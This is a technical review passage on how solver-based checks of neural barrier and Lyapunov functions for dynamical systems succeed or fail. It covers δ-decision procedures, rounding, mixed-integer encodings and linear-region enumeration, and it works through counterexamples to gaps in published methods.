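*Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) presents a solver built on dReal and uses it to find Lyapunov functions, which prove stability. Its pendulum example shows how to get an exact proof from "δ-sat", the weaker of dReal's two answers. The candidate is a quadratic function of two state variables with three unknown coefficients. The query requires a scaled version of the function to exceed 0.5, and its rate of change to be below −0.5, at every state between 0.1 and 1 from the origin. With δ = 0.05, a "δ-sat" answer still guarantees a value of at least 0.45 and a rate of at most −0.45, so the function returned meets the Lyapunov conditions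 in that region without any tolerance.

Their other example, the damped Mathieu system, has no such margin. Its equations are

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂ − (2 + sin t)x₁,

and the query asks only for a positive value and a negative rate. With the same δ, the solver could have returned a function whose scaled value is as low as −0.05 and whose scaled rate is as high as 0.05. It returned

V = 54.6950x₁x₂ + 90.2849x₁² + 50.5376x₂².

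This function satisfies the original conditions for the times in the query, t between 0.1 and 1. Its rate of change is a quadratic form in x₁ and x₂, and a hand calculation shows that it is negative for all these t. The solver's answer did not establish this. The solver needed bounds on t, and the conditions can fail outside them. At t = π/2, where sin t = 1, the rate is positive for some states, such as those on the line x₂ = −1.9x₁.

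A margin slightly larger than δ is a general remedy. Gao had already distinguished between weakening a formula to confirm that a property holds and strengthening it to find parameters. Strengthening replaces each g ≥ 0 with g ≥ δ. The theory allows a solver that answers either "true", which means the original formula is true, or "δ-false", which means only that the strengthened formula is false. A parameter search using such a solver can therefore fail even when suitable parameters exist, but it does not accept unsuitable ones.

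### Counterexamples that are not violations

A second mistake is to treat the state that comes with a "δ-sat" answer as a genuine counterexample. A training loop like that of Peruffo and colleagues can run forever if the correct function has a margin below δ, since dReal may return "δ-sat" in every round. Someone who counts "δ-sat" as falsification can also report a valid barrier function as falsified.

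Kong and colleagues found this problem in their own solver. To test parameters, the solver searches for a state where a condition g ≥ 0 fails. An ordinary δ-complete search may return a state where g is slightly positive, which does not rule out the parameters. The solver then cannot shrink the set of candidate parameters, and they show that it may answer "δ-sat" with arbitrary parameters that do not satisfy even the weakened conditions.

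Their solution is to search for larger violations, with g ≤ −ε, using a tolerance δ′ smaller than ε. If the search finds a state, then g ≤ −ε + δ′ < 0 there, so the violation is real. If it finds none, then g > −ε everywhere, which is enough for the outer search as long as ε < δ. Their experiments used ε = 0.99δ and δ′ = 0.98δ.

The same method can produce genuine counterexamples to a barrier function. For the whole-domain condition, if dReal searches for states where Ḃ + B ≥ ε with a tolerance below ε, any state it returns breaks the condition. The method does not work directly for the original derivative condition, because an equation such as B = 0 has no stronger version. The search can only return states near the zero level, so proving a violation also requires showing that a nearby state has B exactly zero and Ḃ ≥ 0.

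Calling a barrier function "δ-verified" can leave unclear whether its conditions were proved or only shown to hold approximately. The term could mean that dReal answered "unsat" to the violation formula while running with tolerance δ, in which case the conditions hold exactly, not just to within δ. It could also mean that a parameter search ended in "δ-sat", in which case the conditions might fail by up to δ at every state. To tell whether the conditions were proved, a reader needs to know the formula given to dReal, dReal's answer, and any margin in the conditions.

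## Published barriers checked with SMT solvers

Several groups have trained a network, sent the violation formula to an SMT solver and received "unsat". That result proves different things in different papers because the formulas, the functions and the steps before the check vary.

### Train first, check once

Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, in *Synthesizing Barrier Certificates Using Neural Networks* (2020), describe their work as the first to represent the barrier function of a continuous-time system by a neural network. They use the strict derivative condition, so the solver looks for a state with B = 0 and Ḃ ≥ 0. That requires a gradient everywhere, which ReLU units do not provide, so they replaced max(0, z) with a smooth function they call Bent ReLU:

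a(z) = z/2 + √(z²/4 + 0.0001).

It differs from max(0, z) by at most 0.01, and the difference is largest at z = 0.

Zhao and colleagues used the solver iSAT3, which, like dReal, uses interval constraint propagation. To keep square roots out of the formula, they bounded Bent ReLU above and below by straight lines. For z between 0 and 0.05, for example, the formula requires only that a(z) lie between z + 0.001925 and z + 0.01. At z = 0.03, the true value is about 0.033, but the formula allows any value from about 0.032 to 0.04. They bounded the slope of Bent ReLU in the same way, with six pieces.

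If the enclosures are correct, the looser formula has every solution of the original plus some spurious ones, so "unsat" still proves that the conditions hold. Zhao and colleagues checked the enclosures by quantifier elimination, an exact algebraic method for polynomial formulas. The method applies because a(z) is the positive solution of a(a − z) = 0.0001.

Because iSAT3 relies on enclosures, it may fail to confirm a valid function. Zhao and colleagues trained first with small margins in the loss, then raised the margins and continued from the existing weights. They did not feed counterexamples back into training. For the aircraft that must avoid an obstacle, the target in the final training was Ḃ below −0.15 wherever |B| was at most 0.10.

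*Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* trains a controller as well as a barrier function. In one example, the first pair failed the check. The pair passed after further training with one margin raised from 0 to 0.01, but larger margins did not always help. The paper usually set the solver, iSAT3, to stop splitting intervals at a width of 0.001, so a check could fail just because the solver had stopped too early.

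The four main benchmarks of Zhao and colleagues have two or three state variables, and each network has one hidden layer of 10 or 20 units. The final checks took between 11 seconds and 17 minutes. They were still needed even though training had ended with zero loss on a dense grid. If B is steep, the band around its zero level can be narrow enough to pass between grid points, so that no sample tests the derivative condition. Zhao and colleagues derived a limit on the gradient to prevent this, about 1.6 for their running example, but relaxed it to 6 in practice.

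The paper gives the weights for that example, a network with five hidden units, to four decimal places. If the network checked with iSAT3 had more digits, the proof applies to a slightly different function than the printed one. Rounding to four decimals changes B by at most about 0.0014 anywhere in the domain, while the printed function is at most −0.05 on the initial set and at least about 0.03 on the unsafe set. Both the printed and unrounded functions therefore satisfy the first two conditions. Checking the derivative condition for the printed function would require a new solver run with the printed weights.

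### Eight benchmarks in a training loop

Peruffo and colleagues moved the solver inside the training loop. They used dReal with δ = 10⁻⁶ for four benchmarks and Z3 for the other four. The table gives the total verification time over all rounds. The third column is derived from the network architectures they list, and the last column gives the times Zhao and colleagues reported for the same systems.

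| System | State variables | Form of B | Solver | Rounds | Verification (seconds) | Zhao and colleagues (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | cubic polynomial | dReal | 1 | 0.04 | 20.8 |
| Exponential | 2 | cubic polynomial | dReal | 2 | 0.01 | 11.3 |
| Obstacle | 3 | quadratic polynomial | dReal | 1 | 0.01 | 1,003 |
| Polynomial | 2 | tanh network | dReal | 2 | 0.02 | 635 |
| Hybrid | 2 | quadratic polynomial | Z3 | 8 | 15.51 | – |
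| 4-d | 4 | affine function | Z3 | 2 | 0.17 | – |
| 6-d | 6 | affine function | Z3 | 2 | 1.30 | – |
| 8-d | 8 | affine function | Z3 | 2 | 74.62 | – |

Seven of these eight neural barrier functions are ordinary polynomials of degree three or less. Peruffo and colleagues chose activations such as z² and z³ to give the solver a short formula. For the obstacle benchmark, ten hidden units reduce to a single quadratic polynomial in three variables, which has only ten coefficients. They also alternated polynomial layers with linear ones to keep the degree low. This matters more than they suggest. The paper gives the degree of a polynomial built from k layers of degree γ as kγ, but it is γᵏ, so three cubic layers would produce degree 27.

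Peruffo and colleagues report verification up to five orders of magnitude faster than before, on weaker hardware. Much of that gain probably comes from using simpler functions, since a solver has far less to do with ten coefficients than with ten Bent ReLU units, each with its own enclosures. The tanh network is the exception, and its check took only 0.02 seconds. The comparison also involves different solvers and different conditions. Peruffo and colleagues search for Ḃ > 0, the weak version with the gap described earlier.

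The eight-dimensional benchmark uses a network of two hidden units with a degree-1 activation. Such a network computes w · x + c, with nine coefficients, so it could hardly be simpler. The system is also easier than its dimension suggests. It is a single linear equation of order eight, if its last term, printed as 576, stands for 576x. Let x₁ be x, let x₂ to x₈ be its successive derivatives, and define

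y = 576x₁ + 1,824x₂ + 2,356x₃ + 1,624x₄ + 649x₅ + 151x₆ + 19x₇ + x₈.

Differentiating y and substituting the equation gives dy/dt = −y. Let B = −y − 1,000. On the initial ball around (1, …, 1), y is at least 5,400, so B is negative. On the unsafe ball around (−2, …, −2), y is at most −12,900, so B is positive. Where B = 0, Ḃ = y = −1,000. The strict conditions therefore hold in the whole eight-dimensional space, so it no longer matters that the printed unsafe set lies outside X. Z3's time of 75 seconds shows how fast a general solver's running time grows with dimension, but it is not evidence that the method can handle hard eight-dimensional systems.

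The hybrid benchmark needs one more step because its vertical velocity follows one formula for x < 0 and another for x ≥ 0, and the two disagree on the line x = 0. Peruffo and colleagues' proposition assumes a continuous vector field, so it does not apply as written. However, the horizontal velocity is y in both halves, so the state passes straight through the line, except at the origin, where it stays. It is therefore enough to check the strict inequality in each half, with the line included in both.

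### When the solver runs out of time

Peruffo and colleagues gave the solver 60 seconds. When it timed out on the derivative condition, it searched the band |B| < 0.05. This band contains every state with B = 0, so "unsat" there still proves the condition.

Seven of the benchmarks each took less than 16 seconds to verify, so no solver call can have reached the time limit. Their barrier functions must therefore have passed the main check, not the stronger test on the band. Five of these functions are not affine, so their proofs still have the gap left by the weak inequality, which the test on the band would have closed.

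In the same paper, SOSTOOLS, a program that searches for polynomial barrier functions by convex optimisation without an SMT solver, returned candidates for five of the eight systems. Z3 confirmed the candidate for the hybrid system, found a genuine violation in the one for the polynomial model, and ran out of time on the other three. Peruffo and colleagues attribute the timeouts to badly scaled coefficients with many decimal digits, which slow SMT solvers down even after rounding.

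### Fossil and the rounding of weights

Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) turned the training loop into a software tool, Fossil, for Lyapunov and barrier functions. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *Fossil 2.0*, added support for controllers, discrete-time systems and a third solver, CVC5. A user describes the system, the sets, the network and the solver in a short configuration file. Edwards and colleagues call the tool sound because an SMT solver checks every result over the continuous domain, not only at samples.

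*A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models* (2025) gives the formula behind that claim. The last clause is now B = 0 and Ḃ ≥ 0, the strict version, so a verifier that uses this formula must reject x³ for the system dx/dt = 1. The other gap remains because the formula has no clause about the border of the domain. According to the paper's theorem, trajectories from the initial set avoid the unsafe set for all time, but the earlier example of rotation in a rectangle is still a counterexample.

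Before each check, a component called the translator rounds the trained function's coefficients, because training often produces tiny ones, around 10⁻⁸, that slow the solver. Edwards and colleagues correctly point out that rounding cannot compromise the proof because it happens before the check, but the proof then applies to the rounded function. If someone saves the original network and reports it as verified, they are making a claim about a function that the solver has not checked.

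The mistake may be harmless if it affects only the barrier function, because the rounded function itself proves the system safe. Rounding a controller is riskier because the controller determines how the system moves. Take dx/dt = 0.97x + u and suppose that training produces u = −0.96x. A program that rounds to one decimal place sends u = −x to the solver. The closed loop is then dx/dt = −0.03x, and B = x² − 1 passes with Ḃ = −0.06 on its zero level. With the original controller, the closed loop is dx/dt = 0.01x. A trajectory that starts at 1/2 reaches 3/2 after about 110 time units, which is unsafe in the running example. Rounding to one decimal place is an exaggeration, but at any precision the controller that runs on the machine must have the coefficients that the solver checked.

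Edwards and colleagues use Z3 for polynomial formulas and dReal for the rest. They acknowledge that spurious counterexamples from dReal can keep the loop running forever on a valid candidate. They therefore stop the loop after 25 rounds (100 when the property requires two functions) and count the run as a failure.

They ran each benchmark ten times with different random starting weights:

- A two-variable system with a barrier function of 15 tanh units succeeded every time, in 3.4 seconds on average.
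- A three-variable system with a learned controller, again with 15 tanh units, succeeded in 90% of runs and took 12 seconds.
- An eight-variable system succeeded in 70% of runs and took 52 seconds, of which 33 went on training.

The eight-variable function has ten hidden units, but their activation has degree 1, so the function is again affine. The function with the most state variables in this line of work was thus no more complicated than the first eight-dimensional one, from five years earlier.

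The new version of Fossil improved on the old one for harder functions in two dimensions. With two layers of ten sigmoid units, the success rate rose from 50% to 100%, and the average time fell from 102 to 14 seconds. Edwards and colleagues credit a better loss function, better communication between the learner and the verifier, and better code.

### Checks while the system is running

Abate and colleagues use Fossil's results to train a second network, called MetaNN, which takes a description of the initial set and outputs the coefficients of a barrier function. MetaNN proposes a function in a fraction of the time that Fossil needs, so a car can request a new one as it drives. Training does not guarantee that a proposed function is valid, so an SMT solver checks every one. The share of successful attempts rose from 78% with Fossil alone to 99% with MetaNN, which took ten hours to train on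 a laptop.

To get more training examples, they multiply the coefficients of a valid barrier function by random factors close to 1, and keep the new function only if it passes a separate check. Rounding also changes the coefficients, though usually by less, so a rounded barrier function should get its own check too.

For each initial set, Abate and colleagues simulate trajectories and draw an octagon around them as the working region. When they generate training data, they label everything outside this region unsafe, so B must be positive there, which also prevents trajectories from leaving. During driving, by contrast, the guarantee ends once the car leaves the region.

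If Fossil finds no barrier function for the data, the method enlarges the region and tries again, and at a maximum size it labels the system "locally unsafe". The label is a precaution, since a failed search does not prove the system unsafe. Similarly, the driving system stops the car if MetaNN supplies no valid function in time, so a timeout delays the car but is never counted as a proof.

### Can others repeat the proofs?

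Zhao and colleagues released their tool and case studies, but Peruffo and colleagues found that the package did not include the verification step. They could repeat only the training, so they took the verification times in their comparison from the original paper. Two of the training times also look copied, although Peruffo and colleagues say that they come from a new run. The times, 3,165.3 seconds for the obstacle model and 1,731.0 for the polynomial model, match the original averages to a tenth of a second, even though the two groups used different computers. The training times for the other two systems differ from the originals by a factor of about three to six.

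Peruffo and colleagues ran their own method 100 times on each benchmark and report that it consistently produced a barrier function. The number of rounds hardly varied, except for the hybrid system, which took between one and ten. This is good evidence that the loop works reliably on these systems. However, readers cannot check the published functions from the paper, because it shows them only as plots.

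Fossil is easier to examine because its code is public and, according to Edwards and colleagues, the repository also contains the benchmarks. Running it again from another random start will usually produce a different barrier function, which proves the system safe equally well if it is valid. To confirm that a particular network is a barrier function, a reader needs its exact coefficients after rounding, the vector field, the sets and the exact formula given to the solver.

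### Small functions and few dimensions

The table compares the searches and what each group does when a check does not end in "unsat".

| Work | Violation sought where B = 0 | Solver | Without "unsat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Ḃ ≥ 0 | iSAT3 | train again with larger margins |
| Peruffo and colleagues | Ḃ > 0 | dReal or Z3 | add the returned state to the samples; after a timeout, search the band |
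| Edwards and colleagues (2025) | Ḃ ≥ 0 | dReal or Z3 | add the returned state to the samples; give up after 25 or 100 rounds |
| Abate and colleagues | Ḃ ≥ 0 | dReal or Z3 | enlarge the region in training; stop the car on the road |

None of these loops accepts a function after a timeout or a "δ-sat" answer. An accepted function therefore meets the conditions in the formula at every state in the domain, if the solver has no bugs. That proves safety if the two gaps described earlier, at the crossing and at the border of the domain, are both closed.

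Checking with SMT solvers limits the size of the barrier function. The published non-polynomial ones have at most two hidden layers of ten units, or one layer of 20, except for a tanh network that Peruffo and colleagues describe as having ten layers. All the non-polynomial functions are for systems with two or three state variables. For systems with four or more, the functions are affine. The networks that Qin and colleagues trained for drones, and those that Dawson and colleagues trained for a quadrotor with nine state variables, are far outside this range.

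Edwards and colleagues attribute the limit to the solvers, since solving nonlinear arithmetic over the real numbers scales poorly with dimension whatever the training method. They suggest replacing the general solver with interval bound propagation or, for ReLU networks, with a specialised program such as Marabou. Most of the papers above could not use ReLU networks because their barrier conditions need a gradient everywhere. The condition of Ren and colleagues does not have this requirement and can be encoded one linear region at a time, either for an SMT solver or as an optimisation problem.

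## Exact checks of ReLU barriers

Within a linear region, a ReLU network is a single linear formula w · x + b with constant gradient w, so the derivative condition depends only on the sign of w · f(x). A program can assign each unit a 0-1 variable and have an optimiser search through the activation patterns, or it can list the linear regions that the zero level passes through and check them one at a time. Papers that list the regions call their checks exact or derive them from a necessary and sufficient condition, but the programs do not always achieve what the theory guarantees.

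### One binary variable per unit

A mixed-integer program optimises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. To describe a ReLU unit with input z and output y = max(0, z), it needs a variable a that is 0 or 1 and two bounds l < 0 < u between which z always lies. Four inequalities are enough:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second requires z ≤ 0. The solutions are therefore exactly the unit's input–output pairs. Bound propagation can supply l and u. A unit whose input never changes sign needs no binary variable.

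The encoding depends on correct bounds. With a = 1 the inequalities imply z ≤ u, and with a = 0 they imply z ≥ l, so the search excludes any state whose z lies outside the bounds. One example is B(x) = |x| − 1 on [−2, 2] with dx/dt = x, initial set [−1/2, 1/2] and unsafe states |x| ≥ 3/2. This system is unsafe, because a state that starts at 1/2 reaches 3/2 after about 1.1 time units. The two units have inputs x and −x, so the correct bounds are −2 and 2. If a program uses −0.9 and 0.9 instead, perhaps because it took the extreme values from a sample, no state with |x| > 0.9 satisfies the inequalities. The search then misses the zero level at ±1, and the program accepts B.

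Bounds that are too wide do not cause this harm, but they slow the solver down. The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, then splits the problem into the cases a = 0 and a = 1. Before the split, a unit with z = 0 can have an output of up to 1 if the bounds are ±2, and up to 10 if they are ±20, although the true output is 0. Wider bounds therefore let the solver rule out fewer cases early.

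The variable a is also the unit's slope. For a network with one hidden layer, the Lie derivative is a sum of terms cᵢ·aᵢ·(wᵢ · f(x)), where wᵢ contains the input weights of unit i and cᵢ is its output weight. Four more linear inequalities can express the product of a binary variable and a bounded number, so if f is linear and the sets are polyhedra, the whole violation formula can be written exactly as a mixed-integer program.

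When a unit has z = 0, the inequalities allow both a = 0 and a = 1. A program that uses the same a for the output and the slope therefore checks the unit both as active and as inactive. This is enough for a sound check at the kinks, but the program can still reject a valid barrier function. The three-unit network from earlier, which equals x between −2 and 2, has two units that switch at x = 0. Setting a = 0 for both gives a slope of −1, which does not occur anywhere near that point. If dx/dt = −1, the program computes a rate of +1 and rejects B, although the true rate is −1. So the encoding is not complete even when the velocity is constant, unless the program also discards activation patterns that occur only at points where a unit switches.

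### Enclosing nonlinear dynamics

A mixed-integer linear program cannot represent a nonlinear f directly, so the usual approach is to bound each nonlinear term between straight lines. For x² on an interval of width d, the tangent at the midpoint lies below the curve and the chord between the endpoints lies above it, and they are d²/4 apart. Halving the interval reduces the gap to a quarter, but each additional piece needs its own binary variable.

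For dx/dt = 0.9 − x² on [0, 3] and B(x) = x − 1, the derivative condition holds because dB/dt = −0.1 at x = 1, where B is zero. With a single piece, the linear bounds on x² are 3x − 2.25 and 3x, which allow any value from 0.75 to 3 at x = 1. These bounds allow a velocity as high as 0.15, so the program rejects B. With two pieces that meet at x = 1.5, the lower bound at x = 1 rises to 0.9375. The velocity is then at most −0.0375, and the program accepts B.

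Acceptance is still a proof because the enclosure contains every true value of f. A rejection may come from values that f never takes, so the method is sound but no longer exact.

*Verifying Neural Network Controlled Systems Using Neural Networks*, the 2022 paper by Zhao and colleagues, belongs to this family. According to Ren and colleagues, its method encloses the possible values of the Lie derivative and checks the derivative condition on that enclosure by mixed-integer programming. Zhang and colleagues list it among the methods that fix a controller in advance. If the check fails, the barrier function, the enclosure or the controller may be at fault. Neither group included the method in its timings, so it is hard to say how its speed compares with that of listing the regions.

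### Listing the regions along the zero level

A network usually has far more linear regions than the derivative condition concerns. With 1,024 units in one hidden layer and two state variables, the kinks are straight lines that can cut the plane into 524,801 regions. In one such network, Zhang and colleagues found that the zero level passed through only 548 of them. Their method finds these regions and checks each one:

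1. Divide the domain into cubes and compute guaranteed bounds on B over each cube. Discard every cube where B cannot be zero.
2. In each remaining cube, bound the input of every unit. Units whose sign is certain are fixed as active or inactive, and every combination of the others gives a candidate activation pattern.
3. For each candidate, use a linear program to look for a state that has this pattern and B = 0. Discard the pattern if there is none.
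4. Find the sets of regions that meet at a state with B = 0.
5. Solve a nonlinear program for each region and another for each intersection.

The second step can produce many candidates, since 20 undecided units in one cube give about a million combinations. Smaller cubes leave fewer units undecided, but the number of cubes grows exponentially with the dimension. The intersections need their own check because at some corners, such as those of the diamond, every adjoining region has a suitable input but no single input works for all of them.

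For a control barrier function, the program must show that every state on the zero level has a suitable input u. Zhang and colleagues use Farkas' lemma to turn this into a search for a state without one. At a fixed state, the derivative condition and the input limits are linear inequalities in u. By the lemma, if these inequalities have no common solution, some nonnegative multiples of them add up to a contradiction.

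For example, let dx/dt = x + u with |u| ≤ 1/2, and B(x) = |x| − 1. At x = 1, the derivative condition requires u ≤ −1, and the input limit gives −u ≤ 1/2. Adding these inequalities yields 0 ≤ −1/2, so no input satisfies both. The nonlinear program searches for a state and a set of multipliers that produce such a contradiction.

Without input limits, a region can fail only at a state where w · g = 0 and w · f > 0. If g is constant and w · g is not zero, the interior of the region passes without further calculation. If f is linear as well, a linear program determines whether each of the other regions passes.

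### What the enumeration achieved

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with dReal and Z3 on networks of increasing size. The table shows some of their results. Z3 did no better than dReal on any of these networks.

| System | State variables | Hidden units per layer | Regions on the zero level | Time (seconds) | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 32 | 20 | 0.27 | 1.27 seconds |
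| Darboux | 2 | 64 | 47 | 2.0 | over 3 hours |
| Darboux | 2 | 1,024 | 548 | 108 | over 3 hours |
| Darboux | 2 | 512 and 512 | 1,150 | 620 | over 3 hours |
| Obstacle | 3 | 128 | 5,695 | 185 | over 6 hours |
| Obstacle | 3 | 64 and 64 | 6,545 | 11,749 | over 6 hours |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 8 | 270 | 89 | not applicable |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 32 | 207,405 | 13,906 | not applicable |

These networks are much larger than the ones SMT solvers had checked before. Finding the regions takes most of the time. For the network with 1,024 units, checking them took 0.8 of the 108 seconds. The number of regions rises steeply with the dimension. The largest spacecraft network is only 32 units wide, yet its zero level passes through more than 200,000 regions.

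The comparison with dReal is imperfect for the obstacle and spacecraft systems. dReal needs a formula for the controlled system, so it tests one particular controller, while Zhang and colleagues check whether any suitable input exists. dReal could not be applied to the spacecraft because the spacecraft's controller chooses each input by optimisation and has no explicit formula.

The difference can change the result. With a fixed controller, dReal rejected an obstacle network with 32 units and returned a state where B rises at a rate of 1.30. With zero input, B falls there at a rate of 0.0095. The network was therefore not at fault at that state, and a filter that corrects the controller's input could keep the aircraft safe. (The returned state has B = −0.0033, so it lies slightly inside the zero level.)

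### Training for fewer regions

The computation needed depends mainly on the number of regions that the network's zero level passes through, so *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) adds a term to the training loss to reduce that number. The method clusters the samples where |B| is small and penalises differences between the activation patterns within each cluster. Activation patterns change in jumps and so provide no useful gradient for training, so the method replaces each unit's on–off value with the smooth function 1/(1 + e^(−kz)).

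If all samples in a cluster have the same activation pattern, the penalty is close to zero. A unit that is active for half of the samples and inactive for the other half adds about 1/2. Training therefore pushes the kinks away from the zero level. The clusters matter because the zero level would have to be flat if the network had the same pattern along all of it.

For a spacecraft network with four layers of eight units, the number of regions on the zero level fell from 6,371 to 627 at the strongest penalty setting. The barrier function's coverage of the safe region stayed at 98.6%. With two layers of 16 units, training without the penalty produced too many regions for the verifier to finish, while the strongest setting left 13,930. In one obstacle network, however, coverage dropped by about 6% as the count fell from 40 to 13.

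The verifier in *SEEV* is also faster. It finds one region on the zero level and moves outward from there, instead of using a grid of cubes. For each unit in a region, it uses a linear program to test whether the zero level reaches the place where that unit switches. It also tries easy sufficient conditions before the exact ones. For example, a corner passes if B falls under zero input in every adjoining region. With unlimited inputs, it also passes if some component of w · g has the same sign in all of those regions, because one large input then lowers B in all of them. The corner of the diamond fails this test.

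For a Darboux network with two layers of 512 units, the check took 3.3 seconds, compared with 631 seconds for the 2023 method. An eight-dimensional network with four layers of 16 units took 22 seconds, while the older method did not finish in three hours. An affine function already proves that eight-dimensional system safe, so the result is better evidence of the verifier's speed than of its performance on hard eight-dimensional problems. The check spent no time on intersections except in the spacecraft runs.

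### Walking to the neighbouring region

Ren and colleagues have no separate check for intersections, because their inequality on closed regions already covers the corners. On the other hand, they only consider systems with a fixed controller. Their program starts with one initial state and one unsafe state where B has opposite signs. It repeatedly halves the segment between them, keeping the half where the sign changes, until the segment is very short. A region near this segment becomes the starting point of a walk:

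1. For each facet of the current region, use a linear program to look for a state on that facet with B = 0.
2. List every activation pattern that such a state can have, counting units with z = 0 as both active and inactive.
3. Keep the patterns whose region is valid, meaning that its share of the zero level has full dimension and is not just a corner or an edge.
4. Move to a region on the list that the program has not visited yet, and stop when there are none left.

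Ren and colleagues point out that k regions that meet at one state can form 2ᵏ − 1 combinations. In six dimensions, five units of the first layer can switch at the same state on the zero level, so 32 regions meet there and form about 4.3 billion combinations. The older condition requires fewer checks than this, because only sets containing all the regions that meet at some state matter. Each of the five units can be positive, negative or zero near the corner, which gives 3⁵ = 243 cases, and 32 of these are the regions themselves. A program that skips the unnecessary sets would therefore check at most 211 intersections at this corner, but the walk doesn't need to check any.

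In every region on its list, the program then looks for a boundary state where B rises. For linear systems, a linear program determines whether such a state exists. For nonlinear systems, a local optimiser searches first, and any violating state it finds falsifies the barrier function. If it finds none, dReal checks the region. Only a result of "unsat" in every region counts as a proof. The program applies the same two steps to the initial-set and unsafe-set conditions.

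Ren and colleagues tested 24 networks on four systems. Their method verified 17 and falsified the other 7, in each case because B could increase on its zero level set.

| System | State variables | Verified | Falsified | Longest run (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 774 |
| Complex | 3 | 5 | 1 | 19,686 |
| Linear4d | 4 | 5 | 2 | 22,571 |
| Decay | 6 | 2 | 2 | 31,113 |

All four systems are easy to prove safe by hand because |x|² − 4 is a barrier function for each. The seven networks failed because of their training, not because the systems are unsafe. Two of the seven were for Decay, where every trajectory moves straight toward the origin.

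On the same networks, the 2023 method verified the five valid ones for Arch3. In every other case it returned "unknown" or ran out of memory. Ren and colleagues say their method was consistently faster, but on one Arch3 network it took 205 seconds and the 2023 method took 198. They did not time their method against *SEEV*, which seems to find regions much faster. *SEEV* handled 3,984 regions in eight dimensions in 22 seconds, while Ren and colleagues' method took 1,953 seconds for 3,052 regions in six dimensions. The systems and computers differ, but probably not by enough to explain a speed difference of about 100 times.

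These experiments also indicate that dReal can handle the dynamics of such systems and that its earlier timeouts came from searching through the activation patterns. When Zhang and colleagues gave dReal the whole network in one formula, it failed to finish for 64 units in two dimensions. Ren and colleagues instead gave it the linear regions of a 64-unit network for Arch3, and it checked all 98 in 0.26 seconds.

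### When the optimiser stops too early

Zhang and colleagues' theorem requires the true optimum of every nonlinear program. Ren and colleagues object that solvers for such problems often return a worse value, which undermines the result. The objection is correct, and a single region is enough to show the danger. Suppose that the zero level in this region is the line x₁ = 1 with x₂ between −2 and 2, that B = x₁ − 1, and that

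dx₁/dt = x₂² + x₂ − 3.

The program has to find the highest rate of change of B on this line. A local optimiser that starts at x₂ = −1 moves to x₂ = −2, where the rate is −1, and can go no further. It then reports that B always falls, even though the rate at x₂ = 2 is +3.

The multipliers from Farkas' lemma make this worse. Setting all of them to zero satisfies the constraints and gives a value of zero, which the paper counts as safe. If the barrier condition holds at a state and all states near it, that state with zero multipliers is a local optimum. A local solver that starts there can stop at once, even if the condition is badly violated elsewhere. The paper names a solver for its linear programs but not for the nonlinear ones, so readers cannot tell how much this affects its results.

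Closing this gap requires a conservative bound on the program's optimum. The theorem in *SEEV* relies on dReal for the nonlinear programs, and dReal provides such a bound when it returns "unsat". If the inputs are limited to a box, the best input has an explicit formula and no multipliers are needed. If f is linear, g is constant and the inputs are unlimited, the check of each region's interior is a linear program, so any local optimum is also global.

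Ren and colleagues also argue that the older method can verify but not falsify, because its condition for a single region applies only to the interior, while optimisers need closed regions, so the program also tests states on the edges. For a fixed controller, this matters less than it seems. Because f is continuous, if B rises at the edge of a valid region, it also rises at nearby boundary states inside that region. False alarms can therefore come only from regions that touch the zero level only at a corner or an edge, and the test for valid regions removes those.

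### Unsafe states inside the barrier

A more basic gap is that Zhang and colleagues test the unsafe-set condition only at states with B = 0. The entire unsafe set may lie inside the region where B is negative, so their proof's conclusion that no unsafe state lies on the safe side does not follow.

With dx/dt = −x and B(x) = |x| − 1 as before, suppose the initial set is [1/2, 3/4] and the unsafe set is [−1/4, 1/4]. The zero level of B is the two states ±1. Neither is unsafe, and B decreases along trajectories at both, so every test passes. But the trajectory from 1/2 reaches the unsafe state 1/4 after about 0.7 time units. An aircraft that must avoid a tree is a similar case, because the unsafe set is a small region surrounded by safe states.

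The remedy takes almost no computation. If the unsafe set is connected and B is never zero on it, B has the same sign throughout, so evaluating B at one unsafe state is enough. Ren and colleagues include this test and prove that it suffices. *SEEV* in effect performs the same test, because its search for the first region starts from an unsafe sample where B has the correct sign. An unsafe set with several separate parts, such as two trees, needs one test for each part.

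### A zero level in several pieces

The grid in the 2023 method covers the whole domain, so it finds every part of the zero level. A walk reaches only regions connected to its starting point, so Ren and colleagues assume that the boundary of the safe set is connected. Their program does not test this assumption.

The assumption can fail for an ordinary network. On the plane, let

B(x) = | |x₁| + |x₂| − 3/4 | − 1/4,

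which two hidden layers of ReLU units can represent. B is zero on two diamonds, where |x₁| + |x₂| equals 1/2 or 1, negative between them and positive elsewhere. Let every state move away from the origin, dx/dt = x. The initial set is a disc of radius 1/10 around (−3/4, 0), between the two diamonds, and the unsafe set contains all states at least 3/2 from the origin.

Suppose the program picks the initial state (−3/4, 0) and the unsafe state (3/2, 0). The midpoint, (3/8, 0), lies inside the inner diamond, where B is positive, so the program keeps the left half of the segment. It ends up at (−1/2, 0), on the inner diamond, then walks all the way round this diamond and never reaches the outer one. On the inner diamond, B falls at a rate of 1/2, and neither the initial set nor the unsafe set touches the diamond. The program therefore accepts B, although the trajectory from (−3/4, 0) doubles its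 distance from the origin in 0.7 time units and becomes unsafe.

This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem's assumption is false here. *SEEV* makes a similar assumption and says that this loses no generality, because the program can repeat the search for each connected part of the initial and unsafe sets. In the example, both sets are connected, so *SEEV*'s search would run only once, and it would also start on the inner diamond.

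To close the gap, the program would only need to start a walk from every point where the segment from the initial to the unsafe state crosses B = 0. When the initial and unsafe sets are both connected and the domain is convex, one connected piece of the zero level separates them, so the segment has to cross that piece. In the example, the segment crosses B = 0 at −1/2, 1/2 and 1. The walk from 1 would go round the outer diamond, where B rises at a rate of 1, so the program would reject B.

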